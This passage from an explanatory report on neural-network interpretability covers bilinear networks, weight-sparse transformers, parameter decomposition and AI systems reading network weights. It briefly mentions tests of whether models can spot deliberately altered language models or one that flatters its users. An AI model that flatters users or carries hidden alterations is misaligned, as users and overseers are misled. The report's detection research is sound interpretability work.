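Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this property to read image classifiers directly from their weights. Two pixels, p and q, are enough to show how. Suppose w is (2, −1) and v is (1, −2). Then

h = (2p − q)(p − 2q) = 2p² − 5pq + 2q²

These coefficients fit into a square matrix Q with one row and one column per pixel. Both diagonal entries are 2. The other two correspond to pq and qp, which are equal, so the coefficient −5 is split into −2.5 for each. In matrix notation, h = xᵀQx.

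Q stretches or flips certain directions, called eigenvectors, without turning them. It maps (1, −1) to (4.5, −4.5) and (1, 1) to (−0.5, −0.5), so the stretching factors, or eigenvalues, are 4.5 and −0.5. The activation then splits into one square per eigenvector, with each eigenvalue divided by 2 because both eigenvectors have a squared length of 2:

h = 2.25(p − q)² − 0.25(p + q)²

| p | q | Activation | From (1, −1) | From (1, 1) |
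|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The first eigenvector measures how much the pixels differ, regardless of which is brighter. The ReLU version used three units for this, and its exact picture depended on which pixel was brighter. Here one picture, with blue next to red, covers both cases because squaring removes the sign.

The same steps work for a whole image. A digit's score is a weighted sum of hidden units, so it also has the form xᵀQx, with one Q per digit. The eigenvectors of each Q can be drawn as pictures.

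### What the pictures show

On MNIST, the pictures contain the kind of strokes that 3Blue1Brown had hoped to see. For the digit 5, Pearce and colleagues found that the two most important positive eigenvectors match the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two match the bottom of the digit. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, which lower the score, are less intuitive but generally match signs that the digit is not a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right.

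Only a few eigenvectors per digit matter for accuracy. *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, kept ten per digit and lost less than 1 per cent of accuracy. In the later networks, keeping a handful per digit reduced accuracy by only 0.01 per cent.

The most important eigenvectors also had a similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 across training runs, where 1 means identical. One reason is that reordering the units, or doubling one weighted sum and halving the other, does not change Q.

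The pictures can still reflect overfitting. In networks trained without added noise, the eigenvectors put large weights on a few outlying pixels. Pearce and colleagues used this to attack such a network. From the weights alone, they computed a pattern confined to border pixels that are on in fewer than 1 per cent of images. Adding this pattern to an image caused more errors than adding a scrambled version of it.

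Ten eigenvectors for each of ten digits make 100 pictures, or 78,400 numbers, six times as many as the parameters of the digit classifier. But the procedure is easy to state: compare the image with each picture, square the match, multiply by the eigenvalue and add up the results. We can therefore say what the parts do, but it is still hard to predict the output without doing the arithmetic. Pearce and colleagues could explain that a network read one 2 as a 7 because the digit's flat top and steep slant matched the pictures for 7 better, but they did so after seeing the mistake and computing the matches.

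The method also recovered the rule behind Casper's MNIST puzzle. A single eigenvector had a large eigenvalue, and its picture showed the target digit. This rule suits a bilinear network unusually well. The original solvers put an image in class 0 if its score s lay between about −68 and −30. The midpoint is −49 and both limits are 19 away from it, so an image belongs in class 1 when

(s + 49)² > 19²

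One eigenvector can supply one squared weighted sum, and a bias can supply a constant. Pearce and colleagues could not apply their method to Casper's own network, so they trained a bilinear one on the same labels. They found the rule in the data but did not explain Casper's published network.

### Deeper bilinear networks

Bilinear models, which omit the usual nonlinear function, perform almost as well as standard ones. Pearce and colleagues tested language models with about 30 million parameters and found that one with a popular modern activation function needed 6 per cent less data than a bilinear one to reach the same loss. With equal training time, the difference almost vanished.

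Depth is a bigger problem. A second bilinear layer multiplies functions that are already quadratic, so the output contains fourth-degree terms, and a third layer produces eighth-degree terms. *Weight-based Decomposition* traces each eigenvector back to its own set of eigenvectors in the previous layer. In a network 300 units wide, this gives 300 pictures per digit for one layer, 90,000 for two and 27 million for three.

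In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025), Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues simplified all the layers together instead. In a three-layer network that classified photographs of house numbers, they removed about 70 per cent of the dimensions without losing accuracy. The first two layers did little real multiplication. About 90 per cent of their weights, by size, belonged to terms in which one factor was constant, which amount to ordinary weighted sums. The researchers could then trace the last layer's main eigenvectors back to recognisable digits. The network was right 85.4 per cent of the time, against 87.3 per cent for a comparable ReLU network. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper networks to be harder to interpret.

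Eigenvectors can also be polysemantic. In a small language model, the most important eigenvector for the word "swim" responded both to the phrase "love to" and to text about putting on clothes, which can lead to "swimsuit". In deeper language models, the method needs a list of output features. Pearce and colleagues took theirs from sparse autoencoders, so any errors in those features carry over. With that list, two eigenvectors were enough to estimate most features' activations with a correlation above 0.75.

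*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) makes the autoencoder bilinear and leaves the language model unchanged. It found that features in language models often fill several dimensions instead of lying along one direction. The recovered spaces were stable, but the individual components were not.

Writing a network in a new way does not necessarily make it simpler. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey of this kind of mathematics, classes its contribution to interpretability as description, which at its weakest is only a change of notation. One method in the survey writes an entire transformer as a single operator, but the operator is different for every input, much like the 7,850 numbers that describe the digit classifier within one linear region. On MNIST, eigenvectors do more than change the notation because they show that most of the terms are unnecessary,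 but this is not guaranteed for other tasks.

### Setting most weights to zero

Researchers can also make the computation itself simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. A unit with only a few connections cannot easily take part in many unrelated computations.

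The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when they fixed all activations outside it at their averages. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this has 12 nodes, which are units or the channels through which layers exchange information, and 9 connections. It works in two steps:

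1. One unit in the first layer is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether their circuits were necessary. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance. They acknowledge that replacing activations with averages is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would need something like causal scrubbing.

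Better evidence comes from a circuit that predicts whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages the output of an opening-bracket detector over all the text so far and predicts two if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten symbols, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the circuit predicts correctly in both cases. After 20 symbols, two opening brackets give an average of only 0.1, so the circuit would wrongly predict one closing bracket.

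The researchers predicted this failure from the circuit and then observed it in the whole model. They also predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a simple list twice, and it did. Nobody would have expected these errors from knowing Python alone, so the predictions pass the test that many explanations in this report fail.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If a model's size is fixed, making it sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones.

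The team chose three circuits that looked simple and still spent about a day explaining each. The four main components of the quotation circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so someone might find the circuit without knowing the task. The bracket circuit's main channels have 283 such connections, and parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. Some units in the circuits also respond to unrelated things elsewhere in the training data.

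*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models. But one weight can belong to several circuits and contribute differently to each.

### Does a readable substitute explain the original?

A sparse or bilinear model is a different network from the one people already use. Casper's transformer, for example, made mistakes along the curved boundaries of his rule. A readable network trained on the same labels might learn those boundaries differently, and then even a perfect explanation of it would not let us predict the transformer's mistakes.

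Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse and dense networks by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" at each layer that translated between the two models' activations. They gave both models text with an opening double quotation mark, then changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark to indicate a single one. When they translated this change into the dense model's activations, its probability of closing with a single quotation mark rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

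The dense model therefore has a direction that represents the type of mark, but the circuit that uses this direction could be different and much larger. The bracket failures are stronger evidence of a shared mechanism because long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, though different mechanisms could fail in the same way.

Pearce and colleagues instead converted an existing model, TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the nonlinear function from its bilinear-like layers during further training. The conversion used 400 million word fragments, compared with 3 trillion in the original training, and raised the loss by about 0.05. They compared only the loss, so the converted model may work differently from the original.

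### Splitting the original weights

Parameter decomposition avoids the problem of substitutes because it leaves the trained network unchanged. It looks for parts that add up to the original weights, with only a few parts needed for each input. In the pentagon network, the ten weights form five arrows, one per feature. When only feature A is active, the network needs only A's arrow, so the natural decomposition has five parts with one arrow each.

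*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to an output, then trains the parts so that the few that contribute most can reproduce the output on their own. In toy models it worked only within a narrow range of settings. Researchers also had to choose in advance how many parts each input should use, and every part was as large as the whole network.

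*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses much smaller parts. Each part belongs to one weight matrix. It measures how far the incoming activations point along one direction and adds that amount of a second direction to the matrix's output. For each input, a small extra network gives every part an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1, so an unimportant part may stay, shrink or disappear. Training rewards low importance values and outputs that match the original network's.

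The random amounts prevent a mistake that can occur with ordinary ablation. Suppose two parts add 5 and −5 to the same output. Deleting both changes nothing, so they look unimportant, but deleting only one shifts the output by 5. The method treats parts as unimportant only if the output stays nearly the same no matter which of them it removes.

On the pentagon network, Bushnaq and his co-authors allowed the method 20 parts. It used five, which matched the network's five arrows almost perfectly in direction and length. The older method had found arrows about 10 per cent too short. The new method also worked with 40 features in ten dimensions.

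The two methods gave different results for the network with 50 ReLU units and 100 inputs that had seemed to compute in superposition. Both split its input weights into 100 parts, one per input. The older method did roughly the same with the output weights, while the newer one found a single block that the network always uses as a whole. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the difference to the older method's settings, but they had not known beforehand which answer was right. Bhagat and colleagues found that the leaks gave the network its advantage, but neither set of parts revealed them.

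### From toy models to a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a successor method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method removes random amounts of the unimportant parts, and also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. It split 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 parts, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. Many parts had a recognisable role, such as responding to the word "it" or to opening angle brackets.

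When the researchers repeated the decomposition with room for between half and four times as many parts, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In the comparison methods, which resemble sparse autoencoders, the number of features grew almost in proportion to the room available. This suggests that the parts depend more on the network than on the researchers' settings.

The parts reproduce the model's behaviour only approximately. The last column of the table below shows what share of its training the original model had completed when its loss was the same as that of the parts.

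| Parts in use | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A longer search for damaging combinations also broke the decomposition. The divergence between the model's predictions and the original ones, where zero means identical, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. So parts rated unimportant can matter a great deal together. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete resistance to such searches would be too strict, because an adversary can add up random interference from many parts that hardly matter. Small errors add up in a similar way in proofs of a network's accuracy. The researchers don't yet know how much resistance is enough.

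The size of an explanation depends strongly on how strict the test is. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a probability of 0.547 to a closing bracket, ">". A graph of 14 parts predicts the bracket correctly when all other parts are absent, but fails when an adversary chooses which of them to put back. A graph needs 158 parts to withstand a short search by such an adversary. The 12-node circuit for quotation marks passed a test closer to the easier one, since Gao and colleagues fixed everything outside the circuit at once. The tasks and the units of counting differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a circuit may be small partly because its test was lenient.

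Decomposition does not make the computation simpler. Storing the 10,000 parts takes between 15 and 38 million numbers, while the original matrices hold 28 million. Decomposition does let a reader concentrate on about 2 per cent of the parts at a time, but a second trained network chooses those parts, and it would need its own explanation. The graphs also show which parts influence which others but not the functions that connect them, so nobody can calculate the model's output from a graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore call their explanations incomplete.

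The researchers also tested whether editing the parts allows precise control. They found a part that responded to the first character of emoticons and changed the direction that part writes, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". The edit worked, with some side effects. They then trained small add-ons to make the same change. Compared with the manual edit, an add-on trained on ten examples had fewer side effects in nearby text but more elsewhere. One trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit on both measures, even though the researchers had picked a task that suited their method.

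## Can an AI system read weights that people cannot?

Sparse models, bilinear networks and decomposition are all meant to give people something easier to read. In November 2026, several groups instead wrote out a network's weights as text, gave the text to a large language model and asked it what the network does.

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was surprisingly good at reading weights. In their simplest test, Astra received the 17,253 parameters of a network that had learned to play a video game, and had to name the game. It had no code, no calculator and only one reply. It named all four games correctly: Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. The researchers also had Astra edit existing networks and write new ones. They call all of this weight-space programming.

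Most of their other experiments gave Astra more help. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) lists what each one allowed.

| Task | Weights | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | Weights only | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | Weights only | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a network that drives a car | 172,000 | Weights and a record of one failure | Success rose from 0 to 100% |
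| Write networks for three games | 20,000 | No tools | Beat a trained network on one game, lost on two |
| Name the language a text network learned | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 |
| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Python, up to 50 runs of the network | Beat trained networks |
| Say which of two language models flatters its users | 270 million | Python | Failed |
| Improve a language model's mathematics | 800 million | Python, up to 50 runs of the network | Score rose from 7.9 to 48.1% |

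Astra read raw weights without tools only in the first three experiments. It got the mathematics result, which drew the most attention, by writing and running code. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that the language model kept getting stuck in repetition, and that Astra removed the direction in the model's activations associated with the loops. The same approach failed on a model that rarely loops. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the edit is a special case of activation steering, an existing technique that pushes a model's activations along a fixed direction.

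The car experiment is better evidence that Astra can work with trained weights, though it covers only one network and one edit. The network had to back the car up before jumping a ramp, and it failed all 256 attempts. After Astra changed 3.5 per cent of the weights in a single reply, the network succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

### The board is visible in the first layer

Each of the four game networks receives the board as five grids of 10 by 10 cells. The prompt told Astra what each grid contained: the player's own piece, moving objects, targets, obstacles or the previous frame. Every cell in every grid has a weight to each of 32 first-layer units, which accounts for 16,000 of the 17,253 parameters. To see how strongly the network responds to a cell, a reader can combine its 32 weights into one number:

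size = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) did this with three lines of Python and drew the results as heatmaps. In Breakout, the large weights in the grid for the player's piece are along the bottom row, where the paddle moves. In Pac-Man, the maze is visible. Goedecke thinks people could name at least three of the four games from these heatmaps.

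Weights from cells where an object never appears keep their starting values, which is also why drawings of the digit classifier's weights had speckled borders. In the game networks, these values are small compared with the trained ones, so the board shows up clearly in the pictures.

Astra had to find these patterns in a long list of numbers, which few people could do without a computer. Eam and Skye (2026) suggest in *What Did Astra See?* that Astra has a general ability to see images in such lists. They gave it the colour values of a picture of a playing card as plain text, without the picture's width or height, and it correctly guessed that the card was the jack of spades.

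Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the naming test at the Alan Turing Institute in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each gave 12 correct answers out of 12, three for each network. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance. The shuffled text contains the same numbers and labels, so the models must have used the arrangement of the weights. But the test covered only four networks, all of which play well-known games.

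Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on three games of their own, two of them new designs, and asked Astra about each network three times.

| Game | What Astra found | What Astra missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole, with nine holes | The holes, the danger in some of them, and the game's name | The player hits a mole with the "do nothing" action |
| An asteroid falls towards a ship that shoots at it | The goal on the bottom row and the moving hazards on the way | The ship fires the hazards |
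| A shooter moves along the middle row | The layout, and in one run that "up" and "down" fire shots | Missed shots wrap around the screen |

An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, which had much less training, used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six. For the asteroid game, Astra described the layout almost perfectly but called the game Frogger all three times.

Some of the missing information may not be in the weights. A game-playing network turns a board into a choice of action. It doesn't need to represent what the action does, because the game determines that. The weights can show that the Whac-A-Mole network does nothing when the player is on a mole, but a reader has to infer that doing nothing hits the mole. Astra made this kind of inference in its one good answer about the shooter. It noticed that "up" and "down" had strong weights although the player never left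 its row, and concluded that they must do something other than move the player. It put its confidence at 64 per cent.

Small samples can also make a model look more capable than it is. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, gave three of the MIT prompts to a much smaller model and got three correct answers. Goworek and colleagues ran the same model 33 times on each game, and it was right in 50 of 132 runs. It still did better than on shuffled weights, where it was right in 17 of 116 runs.

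### Networks that Astra wrote

Astra also wrote a Breakout network from scratch in a single reply, after reading the game's rules and source code. It scored 517 points, while a network of the same architecture scored 25 after 500 million steps of training. The training was probably poor, since other researchers have reported scores of nearly 700 for trained networks on a similar version of the game. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for three more networks, which scored 514, 550 and 307. To test whether Astra had memorised weights, they invented two variants of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. Astra's networks for these variants averaged 515, while its network for the normal game scored almost nothing on them.

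The written network is very different from a trained one. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are non-zero, and it uses just six of its 32 first-layer units. Its largest weights are 1,000, which makes its units act like on-off switches. In a trained network of the same kind, nearly all the weights are non-zero, half of them are smaller than about 0.08, and none reaches 9.

Goworek and colleagues then asked Opus 5.5 and Astra, working separately, to translate this network into ordinary Python code. Both could use Python to analyse the weights but were told not to run the network. Both resulting programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The models also gave the same explanation of how the network works. Two first-layer units detect the ball's direction, the other four calculate where it will come down, allowing for any bounces, and the second layer moves the paddle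 there. The bricks do not affect its moves. Even without any information about the game, the two models produced programs that matched the network on every possible board.

This gives people all four abilities set out at the start of this report, for a network with nearly 50 times as many parameters as the one ARC could not explain. The explanation was probably possible because the network began as a program. Language models could write good game-playing programs before they could write good networks. Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but its networks scored about 31.

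*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale, with nine language models and 20 unpublished families of games. When the four best writers could design their own networks, 93 per cent of the parameters were zero, and 90 per cent of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. The networks used these numbers to compute logical operations. For example, if x and y are each 0 or 1, multiplying them computes AND, because the product is 1 only when both are 1.

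Lehmann also checked whether the parts of written networks did what their writers said. He took five of the stronger networks, wrote down what should happen if he ablated certain parts, and then ablated them. Of his 17 predictions, 14 were correct. In one network, the writer had described some channels as a flood fill, which spreads a signal across the board cell by cell. Removing those channels lowered the success rate from 97 per cent to zero.

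### Handwritten digits

Breakout suits this approach because a short rule is enough to play it well. Goworek and colleagues chose recognizing handwritten digits as a task without such a rule. They asked Astra to write an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 32 units, without showing it any images.

| Classifier | Correct on test images |
|---|---|
| Written by Astra, average of three | 49.6% |
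| Compares each image with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Trained on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Astra's design was close to what 3Blue1Brown had hoped to find in a trained network. The first layer detects strokes, bars, regions of ink and the insides of loops, and the second compares these with several hand-drawn versions of each digit. The network recognised most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s. Astra did just as well when asked to design a classifier for digits turned on their side, so it was probably not copying a network it had seen.

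Astra had to guess how people's handwriting varies, so the result does not show that a classifier built from strokes and loops must be bad. The template classifier is simpler than Astra's network but did much better because its templates came from real images. Access to data can also help models that an AI system writes by hand. Mehta, Singh and Xu (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, let an AI agent revise its models over repeated trials, without gradient-based training. The agent's models of the visual cortex predicted brain activity better than earlier interpretable models.

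### Correct arithmetic, wrong names

The game networks came with labelled inputs. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) withheld most of this information. He trained convolutional networks with about 125,000 parameters on five sets of images and gave the weights to Opus 5.5, again without tools. He told the model that the input was a colour image but did not name the dataset or its classes.

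Opus 5.5 made some impressive deductions from single layers. One of the networks had stopped training after three updates. Its batch normalization layers store an estimate of how much each channel varies, which starts at 1. Each update keeps 90 per cent of the old estimate and adds 10 per cent of the newly measured variance. If the measured variance is close to zero, three updates leave an estimate of

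0.9³ = 0.729

Opus 5.5 found values near this number and correctly inferred that training had lasted about three steps.

Opus 5.5 also did well on CIFAR-10, a common set of photographs in ten classes. In the standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Opus 5.5 found these two groups in the signs of the last layer's weights. With a revised prompt, it named all ten classes correctly.

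Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7, which doesn't change how the network processes an image. Opus 5.5 used the weights to find the vehicle group at its new positions, but it named the outputs from memory, using the standard order. Its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong. It mistook the car and truck outputs for deer and horses.

The same weakness appeared with a network that sorted satellite images into six types of land, such as trees, water and roads, with 99.57 per cent accuracy. Opus 5.5 described it, with 70 per cent confidence, as a classifier of animal photographs. It correctly noticed that a feature sensitive to dark green favoured output 4, but it labelled that output "frog" when it meant trees. With other networks, it mistook Japanese characters for ordinary digits and photographs of fast food for CIFAR-10 images.

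A reader would have to follow the computation from the pixels through every layer to name the outputs properly. According to its answers, Opus 5.5 read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle. Some of the claims it based on these samples were wrong. In a network that classified images as cats or dogs, it looked at ten of the 78 hidden units and concluded that the top row of the image mattered most, but across all 78 units the second row mattered most.

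Ahmed ran most of these tests only once and on one model. Opus 5.5 also had no calculator, and working through a single picture takes far more than 125,000 multiplications because a convolutional network reuses its weights at many places in the image. A person with the same text and no computer would have done worse.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) let AI models use numerical tools but not run the networks. On ten reading tasks, which included naming what a small network had learned to do and finding particular attention heads in a transformer, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.93 out of 1 and Opus 5.5 scored 0.74. All five models scored only about 0.2 on a group of compression tasks that included proving which units are dead. These results are based on one or two runs per task.

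Goworek and colleagues also tested whether models could find language models that someone had deliberately altered. Astra picked out some of them from their weights but never described the altered behaviour. Newer models may do better. Downes (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, quotes a blogger who found that Claude Fable 5.2 performed much better than Opus 5.5 on weight-space programming.

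### What makes trained weights hard to read?

The Breakout network that Astra wrote and the game networks that the MIT team trained are about the same size, and both have two hidden layers of 32 units. Language models turned the Breakout network into an exact program but recovered little more than the layout of the board from the others. A likely reason for the difference is how the weights were set, since neither their number nor the arrangement of layers explains it. Astra decided what each unit should do before it set any weights, and it left 96 per cent of them at zero. Training adjusts every weight that affects the loss, and nothing in the process pushes each unit towards a single job.

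Lehmann compared written and trained weights within a single architecture of 57,289 parameters. In the written networks, 97 per cent of the parameters were zero. Most of the first-layer channels that read colour treated many colours alike, so they detected objects regardless of colour. In the trained networks, every channel in that layer responded to all 16 colours, each in a different way. Networks whose training had included the test levels solved 90 per cent of them on average, compared with 56 per cent for the best writer's networks. When Lehmann swapped the colours, the trained networks fell to 26 per cent, while the score of the best writer's networks didn't drop. The writers had an advantage because they had read the source code and knew that colour didn't matter.

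Tools may explain part of the difference, because the models that decompiled the Breakout network could use Python, while those that read the trained game networks had no tools. Zero weights probably also make a network easier to read, whether a designer or the training process sets them. OpenAI trained its sparse language models in the ordinary way except for removing small weights, and researchers could explain some of their circuits. A designed network can still be hard to read. A solver took days to work out Jane Street's puzzle, even though it was built by hand from whole numbers.

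Whether a language model can write a readable network also depends on the task. Language models write readable networks for games that a short program can play. No such program is known for recognising digits, and Astra's network was wrong on half of them. A classifier that learns from data can still be readable, since the averages in the template classifier come from data and anyone can look at them. But the trained network gets another 15 per cent of the images right, and nobody has written weights by hand that achieve that improvement.

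A fairer comparison would give the same reader, with the same tools, one network with written weights and one with trained weights that play the same game equally well. None of these studies did this, and such a pair may be hard to produce from the same design. Lehmann replaced the weights in the networks Astra had designed with random ones, then trained them. The trained networks solved 1 per cent of the test levels, while the networks with Astra's written weights solved 89 per cent.

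## Why is full access not the same as understanding?

The people who could not explain the networks in the earlier sections had full access to them, so they seldom lacked information. Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists have offered several accounts of what else understanding requires.

### A correct explanation that helps nobody

Every output of a neural network has at least one correct explanation, which is the complete record of the arithmetic that produced it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this record, or trace, the "straightforward explanation". For the two-unit network at the start of this report, the trace at x = 4 takes three lines:

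h₁ = max(0, 4 − 1) = 3

h₂ = max(0, 4 − 3) = 1

y = 3 − 2 × 1 = 1

As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a trace is also a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input, but it covers only that input. The digit classifier's trace contains 12,960 multiplications per image. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images. A reader can't tell from the trace for one misread 4 which other 4s the network will misread.

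An explanation can be correct without helping anyone understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at every layer, and a trace of those activations meets that standard perfectly. They also want explanations to be compact, so that a person can use them to predict new cases. Compactness doesn't guarantee understanding either, since a zip file is shorter than the original file but no easier to understand.

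Each entry in a list of linear regions, also called polytopes, covers many images. But each region of the digit classifier takes 7,850 numbers to describe, so a list of just two regions contains more numbers than the network's 13,002 parameters. If the network had the maximum of 4.3 billion regions, the list would contain about 34 trillion numbers.

Grouping similar regions could shorten the list. Two neighbouring regions usually differ in whether a single unit is on, so the network often behaves similarly in both, but not always. In the two-unit network, only h₂ switches at x = 3, yet the slope changes from 1 to −1. Anyone grouping regions therefore has to find out which boundaries matter. ARC could do this for its 10-parameter network, which has six regions, and the list led to an explanation. So the problem is the number of regions more than the method.

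Lipton's simulatability requires that a person can take in the whole model at once, which rules out long traces and long lists. It may also rule out a single region of the digit classifier. The network is linear inside a region, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that very large linear models can be hard to interpret, especially when their inputs are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are.

### The level between the task and the weights

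In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of understanding an information-processing machine. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why, the algorithmic level covers its representations and procedure, and the implementation level covers how a physical device carries out that procedure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place a network's weights and matrix multiplications at the implementation level.

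| Level | Modular addition network | Digit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Add two numbers modulo 113 | Name the digit that people would see |
| Algorithmic | Turn the numbers into angles, add the angles and compare the result with each possible answer | Mostly unknown |
| Implementation | About 227,000 parameters | 13,002 parameters |

Full access supplies the network's weights, and whoever trained the network usually knows what task it performs, but neither determines the procedure it uses. The clock and the pizza, for example, are different procedures for modular addition, and many sets of weights can carry out either of them.

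The top row is also less helpful for digits than for addition. The mathematics of addition suggests which patterns to look for in the weights, but nobody has a definition of a handwritten 7 that does the same.

### A chip that engineers already understood

It is hard to judge whether a method can reveal a procedure when nobody knows the procedure. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. It was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring, so a computer could simulate all 3,510 of its transistors, which are tiny switches.

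Jonas and Kording simulated the chip as it started the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They knew that a satisfying account would describe how the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. It would also explain that the part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

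| Method | What it found | What was wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Disable one transistor at a time | 1,560 were needed for all three games, and 186 for only one | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Compare a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong relationship for a few transistors | The ones shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
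| Average the activity in each area | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether activity in one area predicts later activity in another | The registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results | In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers |
| Reduce all the activity to six components | Some matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | Little about how the chip processes information |

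The results from disabling transistors are the easiest to misread. Suppose disabling one transistor in an adder affects only sums above 255, and only Donkey Kong computes such a sum before it draws its first picture. Disabling that transistor would stop Donkey Kong and leave the other games unharmed, so it would look like a Donkey Kong transistor even though it is part of an adder. Jonas and Kording also disabled each transistor in only one way, by forcing it to stay on, and checked only whether the game drew its first picture, so their test had the same weaknesses as ablating a network's units.

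Jonas and Kording had complete data, and a short description of the chip existed, so a lack of either cannot explain the failure. They blame the methods and suggest what would have worked better. They could have controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running, for example by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. Methods that look for a hierarchy of parts might also have helped. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one.

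Work on neural networks supports this last suggestion. The solver of Jane Street's puzzle made no progress on the hidden computation until he thought of hash functions. But someone had designed that network, just as a small team had designed the chip from named parts, and a trained network may have no such parts.

### Is the training recipe the short description?

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that networks trained on complicated tasks have a compact description, because most of what these networks contain comes from a complicated world. They give the example that people know balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. No general rule produces these facts. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable. Lillicrap and Kording argue that brain cells are not interchangeable,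 and the units of a trained network don't seem to be either.

They therefore divide the description of a network into principles and data. The principles are the network's architecture, loss function and learning rule. These fit into a few equations, and people understand them well enough to modify them. The rest of the description comes from the data, which nobody can summarise.

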